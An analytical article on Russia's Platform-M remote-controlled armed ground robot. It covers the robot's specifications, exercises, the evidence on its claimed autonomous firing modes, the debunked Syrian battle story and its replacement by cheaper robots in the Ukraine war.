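# Platform-M: Russia's armed tracked combat robot and its autonomy claims

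## What is Platform-M, and how has the Russian army used it in peacetime?

Platform-M (in Russian Платформа-М, often spelled Platforma-M in English) is a small armed vehicle on tracks with no crew on board. It is an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), a term that covers both remotely controlled and self-driving vehicles. The Progress Scientific Research Technological Institute in Izhevsk developed it for the Russian Ministry of Defence. The army has shown it in exercises since 2014, mostly in Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania. Much of the foreign interest in it comes from a Russian claim that it can hit targets in "automatic" modes, but descriptions of the machine, including Russian ones, present it as remotely controlled.

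### How an operator drives and shoots from a distance

UNIDIR's *Uncrewed Ground Systems Primer* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, uses "uncrewed ground system" to mean the vehicle together with its control equipment. The operator sits at a station with a screen and hand controls. Cameras on the vehicle send pictures to the screen over the control link, which may be a radio channel or a cable, and the same link carries the operator's commands to drive, turn, swing the weapon mount and fire. Whoever aims the gun looks through a camera fixed near it. If the link fails, the operator can't see the camera pictures or fire the gun.

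Early designs show how much operators of remote-controlled vehicles depend on video. Российская газета's *Железные пехотинцы* (2026) recounts that the Red Army had two battalions of radio-controlled "teletanks" by the time Germany invaded in 1941. Their operators pressed buttons on a panel but received no video or readings from the machine. The radio worked over 500 to 1,000 metres, less in bad weather, and aimed machine-gun fire was impossible. Present-day Russian operators watch live video and steer with joysticks and touchscreens, over radio, optical fibre or the mobile phone network. A teletank that lost its signal stopped and waited, whereas some current robots, according to Российская газета, can drive back to a set point or continue along a route the operator set beforehand.

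Platform-M transmits video but, judging by the published descriptions, has no automatic return function. The fullest account of its controls is an undated English translation on Military Review, a Russian military website. Its references to events of "last year" date it to 2015 or later. The operator uses a rugged laptop connected to a separate set of antennas. The robot sends back video and data on the state of its equipment, and the laptop sends commands to the motor, the weapon or any other device the robot is carrying. The link reaches up to 1.5 kilometres with a direct line of sight between the robot and the laptop. This is an important limit because the army has mostly shown the robot fighting in towns, where buildings can block the line of sight.

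### The machine, part by part

According to Military Review, Platform-M weighs no more than 1 to 1.2 tonnes, light enough for an ordinary army truck to carry. It has a top speed of 8 km/h and can climb a 15-degree slope. Its hull protects against small-arms fire to class 3 of the Russian protection standard. *Російські наземні роботизовані комплекси (НРК) у війні Росії проти України* (2026), a survey of Russian ground robots by the Kyiv think tank StateWatch, gives the same armour class, adds that the armour varies in thickness, and lists a payload of up to 300 kilograms.

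Military Review and StateWatch disagree about what powers Platform-M. Military Review describes a 6-horsepower electric motor with batteries that let the robot work for up to two days without recharging. StateWatch gives about ten hours of continuous movement "on full fuel tanks", which implies that it burns fuel. A rough calculation suggests that batteries alone could not power two days of driving. Six horsepower is about 4.4 kilowatts, and 48 hours at that power would take some 210 kilowatt-hours. That is about three times what an ordinary electric car stores, and the battery would weigh about as much as the whole robot. The two-day figure, if accurate, must therefore describe a robot that mostly stands still and watches. Ten hours is the more plausible figure for driving. A hybrid drive, with a fuel engine charging the batteries, would reconcile the two descriptions, and the Russian Nerekhta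 robot has one. But neither account mentions a hybrid, and Military Review notes that production vehicles differed in their components, so the two may describe different builds.

These numbers are modest by 2026 standards. The Impuls-M, a current Russian robot weighing 850 to 1,000 kilograms, carries at least 500 kilograms and reaches 15 km/h, according to *От «Депеши» до «Нерехты»*, a guide to the present fleet in the motoring magazine За рулем. StateWatch lists the lighter-built Kurier, the most numerous Russian ground robot at the front, at up to 35 km/h with a control range of 3 to 10 kilometres. Platform-M performs worse partly because it has armour, which most of the newer robots lack.

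The reports describe Platform-M's sensors as a camera-based sighting system and some form of radar. Army Recognition's *Russian Special Forces have received Platform-M UGV Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2016), which reprints a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, describes "optical-electronic and radio reconnaissance locators" that let the robot work at night without revealing its position. Forces News' *Russia Deploys Deadly Robo-Tank To Border*, an undated item from the British forces' broadcaster, quotes Russian defence sources on "electro-optical and radar reconnaissance". An enemy can detect a radar's transmissions, so the claim that the robot can work at night without revealing its position can only apply to the optical sensors.

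Published accounts list different weapons for Platform-M, mostly because of translation. In 2014 the Baltic Fleet's press service listed four grenade launchers and a Kalashnikov machine gun, while Forces News lists a machine gun and four rocket launchers. A 2016 TASS text mentions machine guns and anti-tank rocket launchers in one paragraph, and grenade launchers and Kalashnikov rifles in another. The Russian word *granatomyot* can mean either a single-shot anti-tank rocket tube or a belt-fed weapon that fires small grenades, so the four "grenade launchers" and four "rocket launchers" are very likely the same four tubes. The "rifles" are almost certainly the Kalashnikov machine gun. The example that the ministry exhibited in Rostov-on-Don carried only that gun, in its PKM version, with a sighting system beside it.

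StateWatch lists a heavier armament for Platform-M, with up to four Kornet guided anti-tank missiles, an AGS-30 automatic grenade launcher, a machine gun and two grenade launchers. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military robotics at the American research organisation CNA, writes in *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* that the robot "can be armed" with a 7.62 mm machine gun or an automatic grenade launcher, together with launchers for either RPG-26 rockets or Kornets. The Kornet would change the robot's role by letting a one-tonne vehicle threaten tanks from long range. Yet the reports from the exercises of 2014, 2017 and 2021 mention only machine guns or rifles and grenade launchers. The missile therefore seems to be an option the mount can take, with little sign that troops have trained with it.

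### Development and production

StateWatch dates the first work to 2009, the state tests to 2010 and the start of serial deliveries to 2014–2015. The institute began the work on its own initiative, although the ministry later appears as the customer. State tests are the trials a weapon must pass before the Russian ministry accepts it, and passing them within about a year of starting work would be remarkably quick. It would also leave an unexplained four-year gap before the first deliveries. Military Review says only that development began at the start of the decade. StateWatch cites no document for its dates, so the early ones deserve caution, but the later ones fit the robot's public appearances reasonably well.

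The robot's manufacturer is also unclear. Military Review reports that after a reorganisation the project passed to another firm, Izhmash-Unmanned Systems, which was then assembling the vehicles. In 2016 TASS still named Progress as the developer, but a different firm could have been assembling the robot. StateWatch's 2026 entry for Platform-M lists it as a Progress product and does not mention Izhmash. The claim that the project changed hands therefore rests on a single translated article. The transfer may have happened and later lapsed, or it may have covered only assembly.

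No production figure has come to light, and sources disagree about the robot's status. Military Review mentions an announcement that it had gone into production and was reaching the troops. StateWatch reports serial deliveries in its entry on Progress, but its summary table lists the robot as experimental and the Kurier as a serial product with more than a hundred built. Bendett includes Platform-M among pre-2022 projects that Russian industry produced and tested "in very small numbers", many of them as single prototypes. A small batch that a few units received and tried out would fit all of these statements better than a robot in general service.

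### Drills, a parade and deliveries

The earliest firmly datable report of the robot with troops is Interfax's *Drones, combat robots support Russian exercises in Baltic Sea rgn* (2014). The dispatch is dated 20 June with no year, but it says that the drill coincided with the NATO exercises Saber Strike-2014 and Baltops-2014. TASS's *Russian warships destroy imaginary enemy submarine during Baltic drills* (2014) confirms the year by describing the same Kaliningrad manoeuvres alongside the same two exercises. According to the fleet's press service, Platform-M supported motorised infantry and paratroopers against "illegal armed units" in a built-up area, fired on fixed and moving targets, helped with reconnaissance and helped to open lanes through a mock enemy's minefields. The press service did not explain how a robot with a machine gun and four rockets clears mines. Small Grusha drones flew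 at the same exercise to correct artillery and tank fire, but nothing in the Interfax dispatch suggests that they found targets for the robot.

Platform-M came into public view in 2014. Interfax reported its use in an exercise that June, and Military Review dates its first showing to that spring in Kaliningrad, also mentioning a 9 May parade there. A TASS text carried by Army Recognition says the army first demonstrated the robot at the Victory Day parade in Kaliningrad on 9 May 2015, but that was eleven months after the exercise. TASS may have had the year of the parade wrong, or the robot may have taken part in two parades.

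Russia later announced deliveries outside the Baltic region. In 2016 Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, who commanded the Central Military District, said that his special forces had received "the first" Platform-Ms, for reconnaissance, fire support, guarding, and finding and destroying targets. He gave no number. The report that quotes him also says the ministry expected robots to make up 30 percent of the armed forces' equipment by 2025. Forces News mentions a plan for the robot to guard the S-400 air-defence missiles in Kaliningrad and lay smokescreens. Guard duty would suit it well, since a sentry can stand still for most of two days and its operator can stay nearby.

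In September 2017 the robot was back in Kaliningrad, at the Pravdinsky range, for Zapad-2017, one of the large exercises that Russia holds with Belarus every four years. *Combat robots & drones used at Zapad 2017 episodes, Kaliningrad region* (2017), a blog's repost of what reads like a ministry release, describes infantry and paratroopers using the robot against illegal armed groups in a town and against static and moving targets. It also mentions reconnaissance and passages through minefields. These details match the June 2014 account, as do the order of the sentences, the robot's four grenade launchers, and the Grusha drones assessing "target destruction effectiveness". Someone in the press service evidently updated the old text. The post is still decent evidence that Platform-M was at the range in 2017, but poor evidence of how it was used there.

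Four years later, Platform-M had another reported "first". On 11 September 2021 the ministry announced that troops at Zapad-2021 had used remotely controlled Platform-M robots armed with grenade launchers and a machine gun. Reuters' *Russia uses new hardware at big military drills* (2021) reports that Russian news agencies called this the first use of such hardware. TASS's *Attack robots were used during Zapad-2021 exercise first time* (2021) reports that the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, repeated the claim in October, saying that Platform-M had seen its first use at ranges near Kaliningrad, where the robots "performed quite well" at destroying enemy troops in urban conditions. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because the fleet's own press service had reported the robot's use in the same kind of urban combat exercise, in the same region, in 2014.

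A narrower claim might be true, that Platform-M was used for the first time inside regular formations rather than in a demonstration beside them. On 13 September TASS (2021) reported that two other robots, the Uran-9 and the Nerekhta, had worked inside regular formations for the first time, at the Mulino range some 400 kilometres east of Moscow. The Uran-9s fired at a mock enemy 3 to 5 kilometres away and covered infantry as it moved. This may have influenced how officials spoke of Platform-M, but TASS does not mention Platform-M in the report, and Shoigu did not distinguish between demonstrations and work inside formations in his statement.

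Such drills can show that the robot drives, that the link holds over the chosen distance, and that the gun fires when the operator tells it to. They also give soldiers some practice and their commanders some basis for writing tactics. Bendett notes several limits. Operators of the pre-2022 robots worked fairly close to their machines, which undercut the aim of keeping soldiers away from danger. Very few vehicles took part, and the events were scripted, with no threat to the robots. The ministry also had not said clearly in public what a unit should do when it lost a robot in battle, or how to recover a damaged one.

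Platform-M's 1.5-kilometre control range depends on a clear line of sight, which an operator loses among streets and walls. StateWatch gives the Uran-9, a much larger robot, a control range of up to 3 kilometres in line of sight and up to 500 metres in practice. If Platform-M loses range in a similar proportion, its operator in a town would have to stay within about 250 metres, well inside rifle range. The reports from Kaliningrad don't give the operators' positions, the number of robots, how often the link dropped or what share of the shots hit. Without those details, readers can't check the minister's claim that the robots "performed quite well" in an exercise his own ministry staged.

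Newer machines have since taken over this role. Петров (2026) reported in *Путину доложили об опыте использования роботов российскими военными*, on the state broadcaster's news site, that airborne troops air-dropped ground robots for the first time at Tsentr-2026, a strategic exercise that ended on 3 October 2026. The robots were the Omich-2 and the Kurier.

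## Can Platform-M select and attack targets on its own?

Platform-M probably can't select and attack targets on its own, and no public test shows it doing so. A short Forces News article calls it "essentially a remote-controlled miniature tank". The belief that it can attack on its own rests largely on one sentence in the same article, which quotes unnamed "Russian defence sources" saying the robot can "direct weapons, accompany and hit targets in automatic and semi-automatic modes". Readers could easily take this to mean that it finds and shoots people by itself.

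### What the Russian phrase probably meant

Forces News doesn't date the claim, name the person who made it or give the Russian text. The article mentions that Russia had "recently placed" Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad, which fits the autumn of 2016, although Russia had sent Iskanders there for drills before that. The Russian original has not been found and could be older than the English version, so the claim has no firm date.

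The English seems to be a word-for-word translation, which is why it reads oddly. The Russian verb *soprovozhdat'* usually means to accompany or escort, but in gunnery it means to track, that is, to keep a sight or weapon on a moving target. StateWatch uses the matching Ukrainian word in this sense to describe the Impuls-PVO, an experimental Russian robot meant to detect, track and neutralise drones. "Direct weapons" almost certainly translates *navedenie*, the ordinary Russian term for aiming. The original sentence very likely claimed that the robot can aim its weapons, track targets and hit them, in automatic and semi-automatic modes.

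The correction makes the claim more modest. Tracking begins only after a person or a program has picked a target, and the sentence doesn't specify which. "Semi-automatic" has a settled meaning for guided missiles such as the Kornet, which StateWatch lists among Platform-M's weapons. The gunner chooses a target and holds the crosshair on it, and the electronics steer the missile to that point. With an automatic tracker, the electronics also hold the crosshair, but the gunner still chooses the target. If the Russian officials were using the words in this sense, both of Platform-M's modes leave the choice to a soldier. The wording alone doesn't show whether they meant something more ambitious.

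### One engagement, worked through twice

The word "automatic" can refer to driving, detecting a possible target, tracking a chosen target, or deciding to fire. A computer can take over any one of these functions without the others. For example, a robot that drives itself through a forest may carry a gun that only a person can fire. A fixed gun with a motion sensor wired to its trigger would fire without a person's approval.

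Suppose that Platform-M is guarding a missile site, a job Forces News mentions, and a man walks across its front 300 metres away.

In the first version, an operator watching the laptop sees a figure, judges that it is an intruder and not one of his own sentries, and draws a box around it on the screen. The computer stores the pattern of light and dark inside the box and looks for the closest match in the next video frame. It measures how far the match has drifted from the centre of the sight, turns the weapon mount to bring it back, and repeats this many times a second. It does not need to recognise the pattern as a man, and would track an animal in the same way. A machine-gun bullet takes a little under half a second to cover 300 metres, in which time a man at walking pace moves about 60 centimetres, so the computer aims slightly ahead of him. The operator presses the fire button. This tracking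 is especially useful on a remote-controlled weapon because video reaches the operator with a delay, so if he aimed by hand, he would always aim at where the man had just been.

In the second version, nobody is watching. Radar or camera software detects movement, and a program checks it against a rule, which might be elaborate (a person carrying a rifle) or very crude (anything that moves inside the fence). The program marks the man as a target, the same tracking routine keeps the gun on him, still allowing for his walking, and the program fires.

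The sentence in Forces News fits both versions equally well, because in both the robot aims, tracks and hits "in automatic mode". The versions differ in who chose the man as the target and who decided to shoot, which the phrase doesn't specify.

Some arrangements fall between remote control and full autonomy. In a 2023 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Samuel Bendett described three ways to operate another robot, Marker, which a Russian team was then planning to test in the Donbas. An operator could control it remotely. It could drive itself while an operator made the final choice of target and decided whether to destroy it. Or it could pick targets itself, with the operator keeping the final say. A press officer could truthfully call either of the last two "automatic" or "semi-automatic".

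### Who decides to open fire

The most direct evidence comes from Russian military authors. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a survey for the American research organisation MITRE, summarises a 2019 article by P. A. Dul'nev and V. V. Korablin in the journal of Russia's Academy of Military Science. The passage on Platform-M lists its weapons and tasks, then describes deciding when to open fire as a problem. As of 2019, Russia trusted that decision only to a human working by remote control. The summary does not make clear whether this refers to Platform-M alone or to Russian strike robots in general, but it includes Platform-M either way.

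Thomas also describes Unikum, a more ambitious Russian system for controlling robots in groups. It can run ten robots at once, assign each a role, send them to favourable positions and have them search for targets, but an operator remains responsible for attacking whatever they find. Since Unikum still relies on a person to attack, it seems unlikely that Platform-M, a small tracked vehicle first shown in 2014, already attacks without one.

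Official descriptions support the same conclusion, but less strongly. The TASS text that Army Recognition reprinted in 2016 calls Platform-M "remotely controlled", as the ministry did again in 2021. So does Latin Post's *Russia Shows Off Military Robot Platform M* (2015), which draws on Russia Today, a state broadcaster. These texts may well come from the same press material. "Remotely controlled" might also describe only the driving, and a vehicle that a soldier steers with a joystick could still have a gun that can operate on its own. The 2019 article is better evidence because it concerns the decision to fire.

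Bendett counts the operators' closeness to the pre-2022 robots among the robots' limits, but this is only indirect evidence about autonomy. It suggests that the robots needed someone at the controls but doesn't show what that person did. StateWatch concludes more broadly that Russia's current ground robots remain remotely controlled and that their weak autonomy is why no real "war of robots" has followed, though it adds that some models contain elements of artificial intelligence. Its pages on the years before 2022 follow Bendett's account closely, so the two are hardly independent sources for that period. However, its judgement on current machines draws on a survey of 32 models. If robots designed a decade after Platform-M still depend on their operators, a claim that Platform-M did not would need good evidence.

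Part of the confusion comes from the word "robot". Another 2019 article that Dul'nev co-wrote defines a robot as a system with artificial intelligence that "functions independently of a human being". Thomas reports that the same article counts Platform-M among Russia's robotic strike complexes, even though it does not meet that definition. The definition describes what its writers would like such machines to become, and Thomas likewise treats full autonomy as a goal Russia had not yet achieved.

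No public account of a test or exercise describes Platform-M selecting a target itself. The robot reportedly hit fixed and moving targets in Kaliningrad, but a soldier at a laptop could have picked every one of them. A convincing test would mix valid targets with figures representing civilians and friendly soldiers. The operator would not intervene, and the testers would publish which targets and figures the robot fired at and which it didn't. Automatic tracking is much more plausible, since weapon sights with that function were common by 2014, although the published reports don't demonstrate it on Platform-M either.

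### When the link fails

A robot can keep fighting without a control link only if it can select targets and fire on its own, so losing the link shows how much it depends on its operator. The best-known examples of lost links involve two larger Russian robots, and neither case tested Platform-M or its radio.

The Uran-9 is a tracked robot the size of a small tank, with a 30 mm cannon. Yuri Borisov, then Russia's deputy defence minister, confirmed that the army had tried it in Syria. The strongest account of the trial comes from Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, who spoke at a defence conference in April 2018. According to Bendett's *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (2018), he said operators lost control of the vehicle 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Later accounts, including StateWatch's, give a combined figure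 of 19 losses of contact, which hides the difference in length. Together the failures lasted at most about three and a quarter hours, of which the two long ones could account for three. Bendett doesn't say how many hours the robot operated in total, so the figures don't give a failure rate.

Among low-rise buildings, the control range fell from the designed three kilometres to between 300 and 500 metres. Other faults were largely unrelated to radio. The cannon fired late or failed to fire, and the vehicle could shoot only when standing still. Its weapons and sights had no working stabilisation to hold them steady as the hull pitched and rolled. This also makes automatic tracking harder, because the target jumps about in the picture.

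Bendett qualifies the account with "if true", and one of the listed faults was interference at a "test range", so at least part of the trial may have happened away from any fighting. The ministry apparently had the robot modified afterwards and bought some in 2021, so the figures describe an early version. Still, a ministry researcher had no obvious reason to invent failures in his own side's equipment.

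In 2018, Anisimov also said that ground robots all over the world had low autonomy, short communication range and trouble telling friend from foe. He expected that unmanned systems would be unable to take an effective part in combat for another 10 to 15 years, until sometime between 2028 and 2033. Since its researchers considered friend-or-foe identification unsolved, the army had a good reason to keep a human in control of firing.

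The second case is more recent and less well documented. On 2 October 2026, during the Tsentr-2026 exercise, Russia demonstrated Shturm, a robot tank based on the T-72, at the Chebarkul range in the Urals. The tank repeatedly lost its radio link with the control vehicle, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Deploys Shturm Heavy Robotic System During Military Exercises* (2026) and 24 Канал's *Российский роботизированный Т-72 застрял в грязи во время показательных учений* (2026). Both outlets are Ukrainian, and both rely on the same report by the website Defence Blog, which cites Russian sources, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

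The ministry gives a different account. According to РИА Новости's *Безэкипажные танки обеспечили поддержку штурма на учениях "Центр-2026"* (2026), the ministry said its crewless tanks have a multichannel, jam-resistant control system with duplicates of the most vulnerable parts. The tanks stopped briefly to fire, then moved to new positions. The report doesn't mention link failures or name Shturm.

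The failures are plausible given the design, on which both sides agree. Российская газета explains that a command vehicle on the same chassis follows the robot tank, or a crew drives it from inside. 24 Канал gives the stated range as 3 to 4 kilometres and says calling the machine autonomous is an exaggeration. Andriy Tarasenko, a tank history researcher quoted by Militarnyi, says that as far as he knows the tank loses its connection behind folds in the terrain. Shturm is intended for fighting in cities, where buildings would also cut the connection.

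Defence Blog also reported that the organisers feared a failure in front of Vladimir Putin and put a driver inside the supposedly crewless tank, which then got stuck in a muddy ditch. If so, film of a robot moving across a range is poor evidence of who or what controls it. Headlines can be even less reliable. Army Recognition's *Russia tests first autonomous T-72 Shturm tank to breach Ukrainian defenses* (2025) covers an earlier test in which one of the tanks visibly had a crew. The article takes this as a sign that neither remote nor autonomous operation was fully in place.

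Terrain can disrupt the link, and an enemy can also attack it on purpose. Thomas cites Russian authors who worried in 2020 about malware, viruses and false commands, including an order to self-destruct. They expected onboard artificial intelligence to take over protecting ground robots from interference. These problems give an army a strong reason to build machines that can act alone, but they aren't evidence that it has built one.

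### Two robots that are easy to confuse with Platform-M

In the spring of 2014, Russia promised autonomy for a different armed ground robot, the Taifun-M. Army Recognition's *Russian army to use unmanned ground robot Taifun-M* (2014) retells a Russian television report on the robot, which was meant to guard Yars and Topol-M nuclear missile sites. Guards would operate it over a secure wireless link and "in the future with an autonomous artificial intelligence system". The ministry planned to place several at five sites by the end of 2014.

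A ministry spokesman said that the missile-site robots would scout and patrol, destroy stationary or moving targets and provide fire support. Two years later, Colonel General Zarudnitsky described Platform-M's purpose in almost the same terms. Russian officials evidently had a stock description for armed robots, and the phrase about automatic modes may have been part of it. Even for Taifun-M, though, the automatic modes were a promise about the future, and that promise is not evidence of what Platform-M could do.

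Marker is a better candidate for an autonomous Russian ground robot. The Advanced Research Foundation, a state body roughly comparable to the American defence research agency DARPA, developed it with the firm Android Technologies as a testbed for computer vision, navigation and group control. According to Bendett's Modern War Institute article, several Markers travelled through forest on their own in 2021 to a destination their developers had set. The run demonstrated autonomous driving but did not involve choosing targets.

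Target recognition was supposed to come next. In February 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the Russian space agency, announced that several Markers had arrived in the Donbas. He promised to load them with images of targets so they could pick out enemy tanks. Bendett could not tell at the time which of his own three arrangements Rogozin meant. By May 2024 he had found no sign of results in Russian state media or on the Telegram channels that had advertised the robots' arrival. In December of that year, according to StateWatch, Rogozin said the military customer had lost interest at the demonstration stage.

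## Has Platform-M fought in Syria or Ukraine?

No reliable evidence shows that Platform-M has fought in either country. The claim that it fought in Syria goes back to a December 2015 blog post. Its only recorded appearance in Ukraine was in occupied territory in May 2023, and was probably a test away from the fighting.

### The battle for Height 754.5

On 20 December 2015, a writer named Aleksandr Popov claimed on Maxpark, a Russian social network, that the Syrian army had captured Height 754.5, a hill in the coastal province of Latakia, with the help of ten Russian combat robots. He wrote that six were Platform-Ms and four were Argos, a wheeled model, and that Russians controlled them from a command post. By his account, about 70 rebel fighters died and the Syrian army lost nobody.

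The fullest check on the story is *Were Russian Combat Robots Used in Syria?* by Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from public posts, videos and maps. Popov's post drew more than 30,000 views. On 24 December a popular LiveJournal blog copied it almost word for word. The next day Sputnik, a Russian state-funded news site, published a tidier version with the same place, death toll and numbers of robots. Popov's earlier posts gave no sign of contacts in either army. Sputnik's article therefore looks like a retelling of his post, and its state backing doesn't make the story more credible unless the editors had their own source.

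An English translation by Fort Russ (2015) called the attack the world's first by battle robots, but Российская газета recounts that the Red Army sent six remote-controlled tankettes against German forces at Sevastopol in February 1942, two of which reached their targets and exploded. The translation also describes the captured objective as the "Syriatel" tower, "754m in height", but 754 metres is the elevation of the hill. By Bellingcat's coordinates, the hill is about a kilometre west of the mast belonging to Syriatel, a mobile phone company.

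The story is right that the Syrian army attacked around the hill and the mast a few days before Popov posted. Syrian, Iranian and Russian media all reported the attack. A Syrian news broadcast of 19 December shows the scene, and Bellingcat confirmed the location by matching the mast and landscape with online maps and satellite images. The footage shows no robots, and nobody in it mentions robots or Russians. Other Syrian reports include details such as soldiers dismantling mines in a tunnel, but they don't mention robots either. Some say Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, joined the attack.

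The death toll doesn't match either. Reports of the offensive put the number of rebels killed at 20 or over 25, and Bellingcat found no figure even half as large as Popov's 70. Pro-government media had no obvious reason to play down the enemy's losses.

Popov's pictures are worse. The one just before his description of the 70 dead is a frame from a news video about fighting between Saudi Arabia and Yemen, posted on 18 December. His pictures of the robots come from training exercises. A blogger might use exercise photographs to show readers what the machines look like, but that would not justify using the Saudi frame. Sputnik left out the misleading pictures but offered no others, although it said reconnaissance drones had watched the battle.

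Bellingcat concluded that Syria "almost certainly" did not use the robots, but allowed that Sputnik might have had inside knowledge. That seems about right. The checks discredit the post, but they can't prove that no robot was on the hill, because a camera crew films only part of a battle. Secrecy is a weak defence of the claim, because once a state outlet had announced a victory, the ministry had nothing left to hide and good reason to release the film. It is still the best defence left, since the Uran-9's failures in Syria came out only later.

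Later Russian statements also cast doubt on the story. Shoigu, the defence minister, called the 2021 exercise Platform-M's first use. He was wrong, since it had been used in some earlier drills, but he is unlikely to have forgotten a battle won without a single loss. Bendett found no significant use of combat or supply robots in Syria. He lists the Uran-9 trial, a test of the seven-tonne Soratnik in "near-combat conditions", and small trials of two light mine-clearing robots, but not Platform-M.

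Platform-M's limits also make the story less plausible. Its short control range would have forced the command post to be close behind the assault and in plain view of the robots. The robots would also have been attacking uphill, and Platform-M can't climb a slope steeper than 15 degrees.

### How the claim survived

In January 2016, *Russian robots on the ground for four-army assault to retake Aleppo*, published by the Israeli website DEBKAfile, placed the robots in a different battle, the offensive that Russia and its allies were preparing against Aleppo. Two days later, after Bellingcat's investigation had appeared, DefenseMirror's *Russia Sending Assault Robots to Aid Syrian Soldiers?* repeated the claim. It reported that heavy fire from the robots had startled rebels in "recent battles", but gave no place, date or unit.

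A general ambition attributed to General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, became a plan for Syria as it was repeated. In the Fort Russ translation, he wants to "completely automate the battle". The remark that follows, that robots may soon wage war independently, could well be the blogger's own comment. DefenseMirror attributes both statements to Gerasimov and changes "the battle" to "the battle in Syria".

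The DefenseMirror item also describes Platform-M as having "semiautomatic or automatic control firing systems". The phrase behind the autonomy claims was therefore circulating by January 2016, probably some months before Forces News quoted it.

Ten years later the story is still in reference works. StateWatch attributes Platform-M's use in Syria to reports in "a number of media", which it doesn't name. Several outlets did report it, but they were largely repeating one another. StateWatch also states as fact, without a source, that the Argo was used in combat in Syria. If that claim also comes from the Latakia story, as seems likely, it is no more reliable than the one about Platform-M.

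### One appearance in occupied Ukraine

According to StateWatch, Russia used no combat robots at the start of its full-scale invasion in February 2022, mainly because the machines had little autonomy and were poorly designed. Bendett records a single instance of Platform-M "somewhere in Russian-occupied Ukraine" in May 2023, which he considers likely a test and probably not direct combat.

Bendett cites one article, which Elena Burdejnaya published with a video on the Ukrainian site StopCor on 8 May 2023. The Russian headline puts the word for "action" in quotation marks, apparently because the site thought little of the robot's performance. No copy of the video has been found, and Bendett names neither the place nor the unit. Video from a Russian training range could have carried the same headline, so the only evidence for the location is StopCor's report and Bendett's acceptance of it.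 His judgement carries some weight because he follows Russian military channels closely. No later sighting has been found, and in April 2026 StateWatch described the robot's combat use against Ukraine as not publicly confirmed.

Khomenko's *Russia Floods Front Lines in Ukraine With 20+ Types of Ground Robots*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet United24 Media, gives the opposite impression. Khomenko writes that Uran-9, Platform-M, Marker and Nerekhta, once demonstration machines, "are now being used in operational roles on the front line", and attributes this finding to StateWatch. But the StateWatch report is cautious about Platform-M and contradicts him on the other three: it records no combat use of the Nerekhta against Ukraine, states that Russia is not using the Uran-9 there, and lists the Marker as experimental.

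The error probably came from shortening a sentence. Levytska (2026) summarised the same research in *Russia uses at least 20 types of ground robotic systems in war*, for the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda. She wrote that earlier projects such as those four "remained largely demonstrative", whereas Russian forces now actively use ground robots at the front. The two articles share several quotations almost word for word, so both writers may have worked from the same press text. Levytska dates the four projects to before 2022 and uses "now" for ground robots in general, but Khomenko seems to have applied it to the four older machines.

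StateWatch's English summary supports Levytska's reading. It describes the sanctioned manufacturers as mostly old defence plants whose products "either did not reach the front or are used to a ...". Progress, which is under Ukrainian sanctions, belongs to that group. The wording is consistent with limited use of Platform-M, but not with the regular service that Khomenko describes.

Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) includes a "T-90M Platforma-M" among remote-controlled tank prototypes that never saw combat. The T-90M is a full-size battle tank, so the article either refers to another machine or confuses two names. Either way, the remark is not evidence about the one-tonne robot from Izhevsk.

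### Why the army left it behind

The army had few Platform-Ms to send, and a unit that loses one of a handful can't expect a replacement.

Price made this worse, although the figures are uncertain. Bendett gives a reported 6 million roubles for Platform-M, about $70,000, against roughly 1 million, or $11,000, for the volunteer-designed Kurier. The Platform-M price comes from the same StopCor article as the sighting. The Kurier price comes from Boris Rozhin, a military blogger who leads and promotes the project, and it covers only the basic platform. Weapons and electronics can cost far more than the vehicle. StateWatch puts the price of an Impuls with a grenade launcher, a machine gun, anti-aircraft missiles and jamming equipment at 25 million roubles, about four times the reported price of Platform-M.

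Russia does buy expensive robots, but a unit can afford to lose a cheap chassis, and StateWatch notes that a robot in combat may last only a few trips. If each machine survived five trips, the Platform-M would cost 1.2 million roubles a trip and the bare Kurier 200,000.

Drones account for most of those losses. Along much of the front, they watch and strike almost anything that moves within 10 to 15 kilometres of the line, a strip both armies call the kill zone. Bendett says FPV drones, cheap attack drones flown by video feed, can reach 15 to 20 kilometres with signal repeaters. Platform-M would need 75 minutes to cross 10 kilometres at its top speed of 8 km/h. A Kurier would need about 17 minutes at its listed 35 km/h, though neither could keep up its top speed over mud and craters. Platform-M's operator would also have to stay within 1.5 kilometres of it, deep inside the zone. Its armour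 would offer little protection, because plating that stops rifle bullets doesn't stop the anti-tank warheads that many FPV drones carry.

The war also changed what soldiers wanted from a robot. Drones had made supply trucks and stretcher parties easy targets, so the urgent jobs were carrying ammunition forward and the wounded back. Platform-M could do some of this in principle, and its listed payload of 300 kilograms exceeds the Kurier's 200. But the army had developed Platform-M mainly to carry a gun, and if the reported prices are roughly right, the Kurier costs a sixth as much.

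### What Russia sends instead

The Kurier came from outside the state arms industry. According to Ukrainska Pravda, volunteers from Ulan-Ude in eastern Siberia built it and later handed production to a company, NRTK Kaps. StateWatch dates the Kurier's reported first use to the battle for Avdiivka in the winter of 2023–24, when Russian troops sent single vehicles to carry supplies or distract the defenders.

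In April 2024 a Telegram channel published a soldier's story that several Kuriers had got within range of Ukrainian trenches, opened fire with machine guns and caused casualties among the surprised defenders. Footage from 29 March shows several Kuriers storming Ukrainian positions before FPV drones destroy them. Bendett thinks the two may be connected. If they describe the same early assault, the soldier's story omitted the robots' destruction. Militarnyi's *47th Brigade Demonstrates Destruction of Russian Unmanned Combat Ground Vehicles* reports that Ukrainian drone pilots also destroyed two Russian ground robots in the Donetsk region that same month, and that at least one had probably been carrying ammunition.

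Production still grew. In April 2025 Andrei Belousov, Shoigu's successor as defence minister, confirmed that the troops had received "several hundred" ground robots in 2024. He planned to deliver an order of magnitude more in 2025, which would mean thousands. By early 2026, according to StateWatch, manufacturers had delivered hundreds of Impuls robots alone. StateWatch found that at least 20 of the models it surveyed were in combat use against Ukraine, and that the Kurier, Varan, Impuls and Omich were the most widespread.

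Fiorenza's *Russia shows more applications of Kuryer UGV* describes videos from March and April 2026 in which troops put the Kurier to new uses: towing a trailer, carrying an automatic 82 mm mortar and firing a North Korean 107 mm rocket launcher. The ministry released the towing video to show the robot supplying its Western Group of Forces in Ukraine.

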